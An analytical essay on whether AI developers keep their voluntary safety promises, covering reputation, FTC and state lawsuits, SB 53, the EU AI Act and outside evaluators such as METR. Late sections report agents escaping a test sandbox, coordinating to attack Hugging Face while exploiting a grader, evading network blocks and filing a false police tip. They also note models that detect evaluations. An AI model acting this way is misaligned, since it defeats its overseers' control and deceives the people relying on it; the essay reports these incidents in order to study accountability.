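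When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for any later model that was clearly more capable. It published one for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In September 2026 it promised to let embedded evaluators into the company, and by November, according to Amodei, it had begun working with them.

Anthropic has also met some of its published goals. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding, by 1 January 2027, more ways round its own chemical and biological safeguards than all the participants in its public reward scheme combined. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it met this goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with reward schemes it had run between April and September. Outsiders can see that the company announced this before the deadline, but they have to take its word that the automated system did better, because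 Anthropic assessed the results itself.

Anthropic has also admitted to small failures that few outsiders would have noticed. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others. Admitting to a three-day delay does a company little harm, so this is weak evidence that Anthropic would admit to something serious. It could report the delay only because its policy had set a deadline, which a promise to test "regularly" would not have done.

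Anthropic had said that its models must not be used for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. According to the Future of Life Institute, it kept to this when the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use, and lost the contract as a result. But when reporters asked Amodei about the company's possible role in a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded that he didn't know how the military had used the system. He maintained that the use had not crossed Anthropic's limits because a human had made the final decision. A developer that can't see what its customer is doing can't give much assurance about how the customer will behave after signing a contract.

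Amodei claims that Anthropic has given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead "at many points" for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi partly agrees. He thinks the company sometimes, but not always, does the right thing against its short-term interests, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways outsiders can't easily see.

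### Which kinds of promise lasted

Some of these cases fit the theory well, and others don't:

| Promise | Cost of keeping it | Could outsiders check? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe what models can do | Low | Yes | All 16 companies did |
| Reward outsiders for reporting weaknesses | Low | Yes | Eight of 16 companies could show nothing |
| Publish a safety framework | Low | Yes | Five of seven companies did |
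| Publish a safety report with a major release (Google) | Low | Yes | About three weeks late; Google disputes that it broke its word |
| Strengthen safeguards against chemical and biological weapons (Anthropic) | Moderate | Partly | Kept, with a narrower security standard |
| Give 20% of computing power to superalignment (OpenAI) | High | No | Reportedly not kept |
| Pause if safeguards fall behind (Anthropic) | Potentially very high | Partly | Withdrawn before it came due |
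| Forbid use for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance (Anthropic) | High | Partly | Kept in one contract dispute |

Developers have dropped one of the three demanding promises in the table and reportedly failed to keep another. Reviewers for the 2026 index say that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also retreated from promises to pause. Keeping a promise to pause could let a rival get ahead. Publishing a report carries much less of that risk, which may explain why developers have mostly kept their promises to publish.

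A promise can be specific, easy to keep and easy to check and still fail. Half of the White House signatories could not show that they had a scheme to reward outsiders for reporting flaws, though such a scheme hardly works unless people know about it. Mistral and Z.ai had still not published safety frameworks two years after promising them in Seoul. A company has less reason to break a promise that is easy to keep, but may still ignore it if nobody important to the company minds.

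Eight rows are too few to support much more than this. The features overlap, so the table can't show which of them matters. Most of the promises that were easy to keep were also visible to outsiders, and developers may have kept them for either reason. The four retreats from promises to pause are not independent evidence, because the companies watch and compete with one another. Three of the rows concern Anthropic alone, partly because it publishes more about its promises than most developers do. A company that had promised less, or had kept no public record of its changes, would have given critics less evidence to use against it.

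The record also makes promises that are hard to check look more reliable than they are. Suppose developers make 100 promises that outsiders can check and break 20, and make another 100 that outsiders can't check and break 40. If outsiders discover every breach of the checkable promises but only one in ten of the others, they will know of 20 breaches of the first kind and four of the second. Judging by those known breaches, developers would seem five times as likely to break the promises people can check, when they are actually half as likely. OpenAI's 20% promise became a public dispute because people who knew about the team's work talked. If they had kept quiet, OpenAI might still appear to have kept it.

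## Legal penalties and the threat of regulation behind voluntary promises

A developer that secretly breaks a promise has little to fear from its customers. It may have more to fear from a government agency or a court, since either can force it to hand over its records. Suppose the developer expects to pay a penalty *F* with probability *r* if it breaks its promise. It can then resist a temptation larger by *rF* than it could if only its reputation were at stake. In the earlier example, with a discount factor of 0.8 and a 10% chance that customers would discover the breach, the developer could resist a temptation of only up to 4. A 10% chance of a penalty of 100 raises this limit to 14.

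### How a voluntary statement acquires legal force

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. It doesn't require a company to promise anything, but what the company does say must not mislead. Under the FTC's 1983 *Policy Statement on Deception*, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who interpret it reasonably and if it concerns something likely to affect their choices.

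The FTC does not have to prove that a company intended to deceive anyone. A developer that sincerely but wrongly claims to monitor its models closely could therefore violate section 5 of the FTC Act. Companies must also have a reasonable basis for factual claims when they make them. In 2024 the FTC accused DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", of never testing whether the product performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000.

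The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It obtains an order barring the company from repeating the conduct, and can then seek more than $50,000 for each violation. Facebook settled charges over broken privacy promises in 2012 without paying a fine, but paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating that settlement. A developer may therefore face little more than legal fees and bad publicity the first time it breaks a promise.

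Much depends on whether the company made a factual claim or only puffery, which is praise so vague that no reasonable person would rely on it:

| Statement | How US law would probably treat it |
|---|---|
| "We tested this model for help with biological weapons before release" | A factual claim, deceptive if the tests did not take place |
| "Our controls are robust" | Probably puffery, unless the context gives "robust" a meaning someone could check |
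| "We believe our controls are adequate" | An opinion, but misleading if the company leaves out facts that undermine it, such as a failed audit |
| "We will pause if a model proves dangerous" | A promise, and fraudulent if the company never meant to keep it |

Under the Joint Commitment, the FTC would find it easier to pursue a company with no outside auditor than one with weak controls.

Someone who relied on a statement and lost by it may also be able to sue. To prove fraud, they generally have to show that the speaker knew the statement was false and wanted them to rely on it, and that they reasonably did so and suffered a loss. Under promissory estoppel, a court may enforce a promise without a contract if the speaker should have expected someone to rely on it and breaking it would be unjust. A researcher who turned down another job because of OpenAI's promise of computing power might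 attempt such a claim, but a member of the public who only felt reassured by the promise could not.

The law gives some audiences stronger protection against false statements. Knowingly making a false statement of material fact to a federal agency is a crime. When a company first sells shares to the public, buyers can sue it over material falsehoods in its registration statement without proving intent to deceive. An assurance in the registration statement for Anthropic's share offering therefore deserves more weight than the same words in a blog post.

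A customer with enough bargaining power can demand a warranty, a contractual guarantee that a statement is true. A bank could ask a developer to warrant that it completed a list of named tests before release, and to let the bank inspect the results. If the warranty proved false, the bank would not have to show that the developer had lied. A refusal to give the warranty would also be informative, although a careful developer might refuse because the bank asked for unlimited damages. The bank should choose statements that it could later prove true or false, which would be difficult with a warranty that the safety team is "empowered".

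### The investigations and lawsuits of 2026

The day after the White House signing, a person familiar with the matter told reporters that the FTC was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. According to The Indian Express, the agency was examining whether the companies had broken the ban on unfair and deceptive practices, and would probably look at harm to consumers from AI systems that had escaped control. The FTC had taken the first steps in its investigation before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack.

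On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which are similar to subpoenas. An FTC spokesperson confirmed this to CBS News, whose article *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that the agency also planned to send demands to outside organisations. According to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, the FTC wants marketing materials as well as documents on security incidents and safeguards. It would need both to build a deception case, because it has to compare what a company told customers with what was happening inside the company.

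Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from people at other, unnamed AI companies, according to Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives*. This appears to be the latest publicly known step as of early December. A demand for documents is not an accusation, and the FTC may close the investigation without bringing a case.

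Also on 14 October, the attorneys general of Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They accuse it of violating state consumer protection laws by misleading parents about ChatGPT's safety (TheWrap, *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*). The complaints are mostly about harm to children and other vulnerable users. But Iowa and Nebraska also cite the Hugging Face attack and other incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke rules (Engadget, *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children*).

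The states want financial penalties and court orders against misleading safety claims. Arkansas is also asking for tests of advanced models to stop until OpenAI has adequate safeguards. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) quotes OpenAI's spokesperson as replying that no system is perfect and that the company would keep improving its protections.

The states will have to show that OpenAI's statements were specific enough to mislead. OpenAI could argue that "safe" is puffery, but that would be harder if it had told parents that ChatGPT was suitable for teenagers while knowing of particular dangers to them. The lawsuits were apparently still at an early stage on 4 December, when *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) described them for other lawyers.

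### What Musk v. OpenAI decided

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI came closer than any other to testing whether a developer's informal founding promises are legally binding. Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI as a non-profit in December 2015, and Musk donated about $38 million. He sued in August 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had broken their promise to keep it a non-profit that shared its technology openly.

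The evidence included an exchange from September 2017, in which Musk wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others made "a firm commitment to stay" a non-profit. Altman answered the next day that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit structure, and Brockman also sent reassurances. But that November, after meeting Musk, Brockman wrote in his private notes, "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A b-corp is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.) OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019.

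In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's planned restructuring. She called the founders' emails "highly suggestive" but thought it was "a toss-up" whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. Fortune (2025) reported that she expected the whole case to depend on that question.

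In January 2026 she ruled that a jury should hear Musk's claims against OpenAI. Her reasoning, in FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), shows how an informal promise can acquire legal force in California:

- A promise implies that the speaker intends to keep it. A speaker who has no such intention misrepresents a fact, and this can be fraud. The judge thought a jury could read Brockman's notes as evidence of an intention to deceive.
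- A recipient who has doubts may still be relying on a promise. Musk testified that he began to suspect in 2017 that he was being "swindled", but Altman and Brockman then reassured him, and he went on donating until 2020.
- A donor can enforce the terms of a gift made for a specific charitable purpose. A gift for an organisation's general purposes creates no trust, so it mattered whether Musk had attached conditions to his.

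These rulings meant only that Musk's claims deserved a trial. On 18 May 2026 the jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge adopted its verdict. The jurors found that any harm to Musk had come before the cutoff dates for his three claims, which were August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022, according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026).

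The verdict form covered only timing, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026), so the jury did not decide whether the founders had made a binding promise or broken one. Musk said he would appeal. In *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* (2026), law professors Murray and Andhov expect an appeal court to consider only a narrow legal point, such as when a reasonable person should have realised that OpenAI had changed. They think the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to hold a non-profit to its purpose.

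The verdict is not evidence of whether OpenAI kept its word. Brockman's notes are more informative, but outsiders saw them only because a wealthy donor sued. Anyone who relies on an informal promise should note when the company first seems to depart from it, because the time limit for suing may start then, even if the company keeps offering reassurance.

Microsoft protected itself better than Musk did. When it invested in OpenAI in 2019, it had OpenAI state in the contract that the deal would not breach any obligation to a third party. If Musk had won, Microsoft could have pointed to that statement, whereas Musk had to rely on emails and conversations.

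### Laws that hold developers to their own policies

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, goes beyond general consumer law. Since January 2026, it has forbidden developers of frontier models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or how they manage it. Broadly, a catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The ban does not cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

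Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish a safety framework, comply with it, and not mislead anyone about whether they do. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. That is less than half an hour's revenue for OpenAI, which took in more than $20 billion in 2025, so bad publicity may deter it more than the fine. Smaller developers are also banned from making false statements, but the penalty clause does not cover them.

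SB 53 still lets a large developer change its framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the law would not have stopped Anthropic from withdrawing its promise to pause. It makes a developer's assurance that it follows its current policy much more reliable, but adds little to the reliability of an assurance that it will still have that policy next year.

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models in the EU. Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they meet these duties, and those that don't sign it must show compliance in another adequate way. Signatories with the most capable models commit to writing and following a safety framework, and to reporting on each of those models to the European Commission.

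The Commission can fine a company if it finds that the company infringed the Act intentionally or through negligence, but breaking the code isn't enough by itself. Under Article 101, which has applied since 2 August 2026, the fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be about $600 million. The Commission can also fine a company that gives incorrect or misleading information in answer to a formal request.

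Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. It does not specify how, though the Commission has indicated that they may count in a company's favour. The Commission will presumably check whether the company kept its commitments, since it would be odd to reward a company for signing a code it then ignored. If a developer in talks with the Commission offers to reduce a serious risk, Article 93 lets the Commission make that offer legally binding.

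### How the threat of a law can produce a promise

Companies sometimes make voluntary promises because they expect something worse if they don't. Segerson and Miceli (1998) modelled this in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* as a bargain between a polluter and a regulator. Suppose a new law would cost a developer 100, and there is a 50% chance that legislators will pass it if there is no voluntary agreement. The developer will accept voluntary measures that cost up to 50 if they remove the threat. If the chance falls to 10%, it will accept measures that cost only up to 10.

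The result also depends on who has the stronger bargaining position. If the regulator can make the final offer, it may get measures worth nearly 50. If the developer can, it only has to offer enough to leave the regulator no worse off than if the regulator relied on the legislature, which might not act. Voluntary measures can still be better for both sides than a law, because the developer can choose the cheapest way to reach a given level of safety.

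This bargain explains why a company would make a promise, but not why it would keep that promise once the threat is gone. The 2023 White House commitments preceded an executive order that Trump later revoked. In 2026 the threat of federal legislation again looks weak. Kansas Attorney General Kris Kobach complained that Congress had received more than 150 bills on AI, most of which had not reached a committee vote, according to HPPR's *Kansas attorney general and others move to sue OpenAI in state courts* (2026). He called it "foolish" to wait for Congress, and in his case federal inaction led to state lawsuits.

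### A model of pledges with sanctions

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) modeled two developers racing for a prize of 10,000. Each is free to make a safety pledge but faces a sanction for breaking it. A developer that takes precautions needs 100 rounds on average to finish. One that skips them moves 1.5 times as fast and saves a small cost each round, but may suffer a disaster and lose everything.

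If the chance of disaster is 50%, the developers' average earnings per round are as follows, leaving out the small costs and earnings along the way:

| | Rival takes precautions | Rival skips them |
|---|---|---|
| Developer takes precautions | 50 | 0 |
| Developer skips them | 75 | 37.5 |

When the chance of disaster is between about 33% and 78%, each developer earns more by skipping precautions whatever its rival does, yet both would be better off if both took them. Above that range, developers tend to take precautions without any pressure. Below it, Han and colleagues count skipping precautions as good for everyone, because the developers reach the prize sooner.

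Before the race, each developer can pledge to take precautions, and the pledge takes effect only if both make it. This gives five possible strategies:

- pledge, and take precautions if the rival pledges too
- do the same, and also punish a rival that breaks its pledge
- pledge and then skip precautions
- refuse to pledge and skip precautions openly
- refuse to pledge but take precautions anyway

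Punishing a developer that breaks its pledge slows down both that developer and the punisher. Han and colleagues simulated 100 developers that tended to copy whichever strategies earned most. When the risk of disaster was low, most developers refused to pledge and skipped precautions. When the risk was in the lower part of the middle range, most pledged, kept their word and punished cheats. At higher risks, most took precautions without pledging. If punishment slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers that pledged and then cheated survived.

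Punishment by an outside institution gave similar results, though a weaker sanction worked less well in the middle range. Han and colleagues compared punishing only developers that broke a pledge with punishing every developer that skipped precautions. Punishing them all discouraged risk-taking even where it was beneficial in the model, while the pledge-based scheme left developers that refused to pledge unpunished.

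The case against punishing everyone depends on the model's assumption that a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. At a 20% risk, two developers that skip precautions earn a combined 120 per round, compared with 100 for two that take them. But if each disaster also cost the public more than about 6,700, or two-thirds of the prize, the faster race would leave society worse off. The developers would not bear that loss, so it would give them no reason to pledge.

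Other assumptions in the model also make pledges more likely to work. Its race is short and has only two competitors, and a developer can always tell that its rival has cheated. A real developer may not find out for years that a rival skipped its tests. The Joint Commitment also lacks the sanction that the model depends on.

### What happened to voluntary programmes in other industries

After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people in 1984, the chemical industry's main US trade association launched a large voluntary programme called Responsible Care and required its members to adopt the programme's safety and environmental principles. In its early years, the programme had no outside certification and did not openly punish members that fell short.

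King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, with non-members, using data on about 3,600 US plants from 1987 to 1996. Members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members after the programme began. King and Lenox also found that dirtier companies were more likely to join, which can make such a comparison misleading.

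Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for this. They studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001, and estimated that joining the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside it. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equals about four years of progress. However, plants reported their own emissions, and members might have reported theirs more fully.

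The same two researchers found a better result for accidents. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) estimated that Responsible Care prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of around 69%. This may be because an explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its workers, while much of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. If AI developers behave similarly, their promises to protect their own model weights should be more reliable than those to prevent harm to strangers.

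Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, asked when companies keep voluntary promises. They studied US industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had promised the government to look for their own violations. Sites were more likely to follow through if inspectors watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to follow through if they had promised under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor record of obeying the law.

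This is compatible with Segerson and Miceli because the two studies concern different stages. A threat may get a reluctant company to sign a promise, but that company has less reason than a willing one to keep it when nobody is checking. Regular inspection makes the promise harder to break. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement. For AI, this suggests giving less weight to a pledge made under pressure unless someone checks whether the developer keeps it.

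### Whether public promises can take the place of a law

The Cato Institute argues that the Joint Commitment is more than self-regulation because the promises are public, so the FTC can punish companies that break them. The companies stay free to adapt their methods as the technology changes. If something goes wrong, audits would help a court distinguish recklessness from a true accident. Courts might also treat the four points as the normal standard of care, which could extend them to companies that never signed.

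David Robinson, who recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, disagrees. "This is no substitute for hard law", he told the Associated Press in a report carried by KSL, adding that the accord gives companies a lot of freedom. He pointed out that model generations are now only weeks apart. An FTC case can take years, so a company could release many more models before a court decided whether it had misled anyone about the first. In the same report, Sarah Myers West, a former FTC adviser who now co-leads the AI Now Institute, noted that the new accord lacks the specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports that the 2023 commitments included.

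Robinson has the better case on enforcement. The Cato Institute's argument depends on the FTC being able to prove a promise false, and most of the Joint Commitment's wording is too vague for that. It also depends on the FTC wanting to act. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is investigating the companies while serving on Trump's new AI task force, which is meant to keep the United States ahead. The Cato Institute itself objects that nobody has defined the government's powers, so an administration could punish a company it disliked and leave others alone. A developer that fears this may work harder to stay on good terms with the White House than to keep its promises.

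But a law that required the same four things in the same words would not help much either. To do more, it would have to define "robust", set standards for auditors and give someone the right to see the auditors' findings. Until Congress passes such a law, the FTC can at least act against specific false statements, and the states have shown they will not wait for Congress.

### When penalties lead companies to promise less

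A company can avoid a penalty for false statements by making fewer false statements, or by making its statements too vague to be false. Suppose a specific promise, such as "we complete these ten tests before every release", is worth 10 to a developer. A vague one, such as "we test responsibly", is worth 4 and carries no legal risk. A careful developer has a 5% chance of breaking the specific promise by accident, and a careless one has a 60% chance of breaking it. If either breaks it, there is a 50% chance that the authorities find out and impose the penalty.

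| Penalty | Careful developer's expected penalty | Careless developer's expected penalty | Who makes the specific promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 3 | Both |
| 100 | 2.5 | 30 | Only the careful developer |
| 300 | 7.5 | 90 | Neither |

With any penalty between 20 and 240, the careful developer makes the specific promise and the careless one makes the vague promise. If the penalty is smaller, both make the specific promise, and if it is larger, both make the vague one, so in either case outsiders cannot tell the developers apart by their promises. Lawmakers can widen the useful range by excusing honest mistakes, as SB 53 does for reasonable statements made in good faith. This lowers the careful developer's expected penalty much more than the careless one's, if courts can tell a mistake from neglect.

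Lawmakers can also require developers to publish a framework, as SB 53 does for large developers, so that they can't avoid liability by publishing nothing. But each developer still decides much of what its framework promises, and a demanding framework gives the attorney general more to enforce than a modest one. A legal minimum for the content would reduce the advantage of promising less.

In October 2026, Anthropic voluntarily disclosed that its agents had submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website. KSL reports that the White House responded by calling notification and remediation "not optional". If officials punish disclosed incidents more harshly than hidden ones, every developer will have less reason to keep its promise to report.

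## What outside checks add to a developer's word

Reputation and penalties deter false assurances only if someone can find out that the assurances are false. An outside assessor can look at evidence that customers and officials never see. If a developer could easily have proved its claim through an outside check and didn't, it may be hiding something.

### Why silence can count against a developer

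Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, worked this out for sellers who know more about their goods than buyers do. In their models, the seller can withhold a fact but, unlike a speaker engaged in cheap talk, can't lie about it.

Suppose developers' safety controls are strong, middling or weak, and each quality is equally common. A customer would pay 100 for a model with strong controls, 50 for one with middling controls and 30 for one with weak controls. If proof costs nothing, the argument runs as follows:

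1. If every developer stays silent, the customer pays the average, 60. A developer with strong controls can get 100 by proving it, so it does.
2. The customer now knows that a silent developer has middling or weak controls, and offers the average of those, 40. A developer with middling controls can get 50 by proving it, so it does too.
3. Only developers with weak controls are still silent, and the customer pays them 30.

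Economists call this unravelling. The customer ends up knowing every developer's quality, even though the weak ones never admitted anything.

Fewer developers prove how good their controls are if proof is expensive. If proof costs 25, a developer with strong controls still gains by offering it, because it keeps 75 instead of the 60 it would get by staying silent. A developer with middling controls would keep only 25, less than the 30 it would get if the customer assumed the worst, so it stays silent. The customer can't tell middling developers from weak ones, so it pays both 40.

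A developer that proves its claims risks exposing sensitive information, in addition to paying an auditor. Rivals could use detailed test logs to learn how it trains its models, and hackers could use them to find weaknesses in its network.

A developer may also have no proof to offer. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) showed that unravelling can fail if investors aren't sure whether a company's managers have any information to disclose. In the example, suppose proof is free again, but half the developers of each quality have never run the necessary tests. Some silent developers then have strong controls that they can't demonstrate, so the customer's offer to a silent developer rises to 52. A developer that can prove its controls are middling would get only 50 by doing so. It does better by staying silent, because the customer can't distinguish it from the developers that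 never tested.

A customer can first ask whether the developer ran a particular test. A refusal to share the result is stronger evidence that it was bad if the developer has confirmed running the test. The Joint Commitment helps a little, because a signatory that gets the outside assessment it promised can't later claim to have no findings to publish, though it can still cite trade secrets or security as a reason to withhold them.

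Even the developer may lack proof of its assurances about some models. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that recent models can detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour. He argues that disclosure can overcome trade secrecy, but that even access to a model's weights and training logs doesn't solve this problem. He offers his broader pattern as a hypothesis, based on six cases that he rated alone.

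### What assessors can see and publish

An assessor who keeps evidence confidential can lower the cost of proof, because the developer shows the evidence to only a few people and only their conclusions become public. If this cut the cost from 25 to 5 in the first example, a developer with middling controls would get 45 by proving its quality and 40 by staying silent, so it would choose to prove it. Customers would then have to trust the assessor instead of the developer.

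In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices and kept its commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trained its models. As a precedent, he cited the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Altman called the idea great and promised that "we will do the same" at OpenAI, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

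Anthropic chose METR, a non-profit that studies whether AI systems could cause catastrophic harm. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by 15 October six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic worries that architectural details could leak because the evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

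METR can publish its findings about risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can insist on redactions in a few narrow categories, but METR can publicly object to them without revealing what was removed. Readers can't see whether a redacted passage hides a trade secret or an embarrassing failure, but METR can, so whether it objects helps them interpret the redaction.

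Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and needs the company's approval to publish. A favourable review from SecureBio therefore deserves less weight than an equally favourable one from METR, because Anthropic could stop SecureBio from publishing an unfavourable one. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after this review.

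Anthropic requires that evaluators own no shares in the company and not depend on it financially, according to Clubic, but it still decides whom to invite. Before Anthropic announced these terms, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published. METR had asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and to disclose any limits on access.

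Six people can examine only part of what a large developer does. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell welcomes the arrangement but warns that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and expects them to spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents. METR used to be careful about calling its work an audit, and wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not intended to claim to have audited anything.

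An outside review can also depend on the developer's word. When METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report in 2025, it read an internal critique in full, but it also asked the company to complete a checklist confirming assumptions its assessment would depend on. METR could not publish the answers, so readers of the review had to rely partly on assurances they couldn't see. METR did more direct testing in 2026, when a staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents. METR reported that this uncovered several new vulnerabilities.

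The Joint Commitment requires much less than Anthropic gave METR, because each signatory can decide what to show its auditor and keep the findings private. The companies have at least agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Sanger traces the idea of embedded experts to the inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency, who come from countries around the world, whereas AI developers pick their own assessors. In November, Amodei proposed that legislation cover both auditing and embedded evaluators.

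*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish thorough checks from shallow ones. Brundage leads the non-profit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). At level 1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and with limited access, much as outside testers already do. At level 4, they check continuously, using methods that should work even if the developer tries to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

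A customer would know from an audit's level how deeply the auditor had looked, but would still have to ask who chose and paid the auditor and who received the full findings.

### How the account of the Hugging Face attack changed

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how much an outside investigation can add to a developer's account. OpenAI announced that month that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the platform during an evaluation of their hacking abilities. The company believed they had done so to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

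On 26 August OpenAI published a longer report. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared the same day. Two METR researchers wrote it with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. The two reports changed the July account in three ways.

The attack was much larger than "two models" suggested. According to METR's figures, as summarised in Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some 700 of them took part in the attack. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's statement, since a company can run hundreds of agents on one model. But someone who read only the statement would have had little idea that the agents had organised themselves.

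The motive also looked different. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the investigators found the agents had been trying to get an automated grader to accept their cheating, and that the attack became part of their research into how to exploit the grader. If the developer had promised better protection for the test answers, that fix would have done little about agents that were studying the grader.

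The third change, and perhaps the most damaging, came from OpenAI itself. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the company disclosed that an internal team had noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the open internet. OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* adds that OpenAI blocked that access, but agents kept finding other ways out. When their activity caused an outage in early July, the managers handling it did not know agents were using the system to communicate.

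OpenAI may have given its July account in good faith, because different people in the company knew different parts of the story and perhaps nobody had put them together yet. It may have been more open in August because outsiders had read some of its logs and were about to publish, though it might have disclosed the May warning anyway.

OpenAI set strict terms for the investigation, according to *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a *New York Times* article reprinted in The Indian Express. The researchers could read the logs only in OpenAI's offices and could cover only the week of the attack. OpenAI first invited them for two days, then asked them back twice, for a total of six days. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers, said that their view of the incident changed "in big ways" over the six days, and that they did not understand how the agents had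 organised themselves until the last day. If they had left after two days, they would probably have published a rather different account.

The one-week limit also affects what METR's report can prove. OpenAI's report covers the full two months, but in less depth. Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, thinks the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure probably matters more for judging how severe the incident was and whether the company is fixing the problem. METR's report is good evidence of how the agents behaved during the attack, but weak evidence for any later assurance that OpenAI has its systems under control.

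The investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts to analyse, so they used AI, relying heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, said the agents' own reasoning often swayed this analysis. The team did not catch the model lying but wrote in its report, quoted by Mother Jones, that it was "not confident we would have detected it". So an outside check on a developer may depend on the developer's own product.

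METR also needs developers to give it access. In its report, it thanked OpenAI and said in a footnote that its work depends on "strong working relationships with companies". Relying on such relationships gives an evaluator a reason not to upset the developer, and it could feel that pressure even if it takes no money. This is not evidence that METR softened its findings, which were embarrassing for OpenAI.

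*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the FTC's investigation of AI developers also covers METR. The agency does not appear to have explained why. METR's work on the Hugging Face attack can't be the original reason, because the FTC opened the investigation before the attack came to light. A plausible explanation is that METR has seen several developers' internal records, which the FTC could compare with what the companies told their customers.

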